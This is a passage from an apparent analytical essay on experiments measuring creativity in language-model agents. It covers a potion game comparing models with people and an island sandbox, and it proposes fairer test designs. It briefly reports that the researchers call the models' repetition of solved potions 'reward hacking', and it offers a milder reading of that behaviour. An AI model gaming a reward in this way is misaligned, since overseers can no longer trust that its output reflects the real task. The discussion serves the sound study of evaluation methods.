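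Prompting had a limited effect on the models' behaviour. When the researchers told Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen to reason step by step, all three became more successful in the free trials, and GPT-5 and Qwen lost less in the test. GPT-5's choice of goals stayed much the same, while Gemini switched to repeating goals less often than people and rotating through them more. Telling Gemini and GPT-5 to act as human participants had small and inconsistent effects. The main differences remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words.

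The researchers describe the repetition of solved potions as reward hacking. A milder reading is that the models treated each successful potion as the point of the game, which is reasonable when the game isn't presented as a test. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, but the extra runs suggest that this doesn't explain its choice of goals.

The finding that runs of one model resemble each other more than people do also depends on the comparison class. Fifty runs of GPT-5 are more like one person playing fifty times without remembering the earlier games than like fifty people. The lack of variety is a serious problem for replacing survey respondents with a model, but it doesn't show that a single run is less creative than a single person. The game also offered only six goals, and players couldn't invent their own. The experiment therefore tests how players divide their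 effort among given goals, which is a smaller part of creativity than inventing a new goal, such as making up basketball on an island.

### Counting new things

The agents on the island could make up goals, but measuring the results is harder. For the timelines, a model had to choose from 25 activity labels, including five catch-alls such as "other building". An anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat all count as "drawing", so an agent that has drawn one adds nothing to its total by drawing the others. Unforeseen activities end up in a catch-all. Cloos and colleagues point out that the list limits how much diversity the measure can detect.

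The five-minute minimum for a labelled stretch is sensible for describing how an agent spends its day, but an invention may take only a few seconds. Agent 1's first mid-jump throw would not appear on the timeline unless the agent kept experimenting with it.

A longer list creates the opposite problem. If a labeller can add new names without limit, "butterfly" and "moth" become two activities, and with fine enough labels everything an agent does is new. Baker and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained agents with a reward for reaching rarely visited states. The agents moved the boxes a lot when a state consisted only of the boxes' positions. When rotations, velocities and other details were added, the agents moved them much less, presumably because they could reach new states without doing anything interesting. Someone has to decide which differences matter, whether novelty is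 used to reward agents or to score them.

Model judges may also favour vivid narration, since they rely on the agent's words to interpret its actions. Nobody has shown that this happened on the island. To check, researchers could keep the actions the same, rewrite the narration in a flat style and have the judge score the run again.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to choose the comparison class before the run, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever observer happens to be surprised. Hughes and colleagues similarly require the observer to fix its measure of error without any knowledge of the system.

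To judge whether a language-model agent's idea came from its experience, researchers could compare it with the model's first ideas. Before the run, they could describe the cubes, the rock and the ring to the model a few hundred times and ask what it would do with them. The resulting list would probably include basketball and constellations, but not standing inside the ring by walking off the island. An idea that wasn't on the list would be more likely to have come from the agent's experience.

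The world should also contain rules that contradict familiar physics. For example, a block thrown during a jump could lose height when the agent is rising and gain height when the agent is falling. An agent that relied on recall would record the usual explanation, while one that learned from its throws would find the reversed rule. The random-action comparison group suggested for the island would be useful here too.

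The study should include many people and several models, all playing with the same controls, time and notes. Judges who don't know which player is which could then compare recordings without narration. The runs would have to be long enough to show whether the novelty continues or levels off.

Researchers need to measure value separately from novelty, because a strange action may be useless. To test a technique, they could give a player's note to a fresh agent and see whether it can do something it couldn't do before. Drawings and games have no such use, but researchers could put several agents in one world and count how often other agents, unprompted, take up a game that one of them invented.
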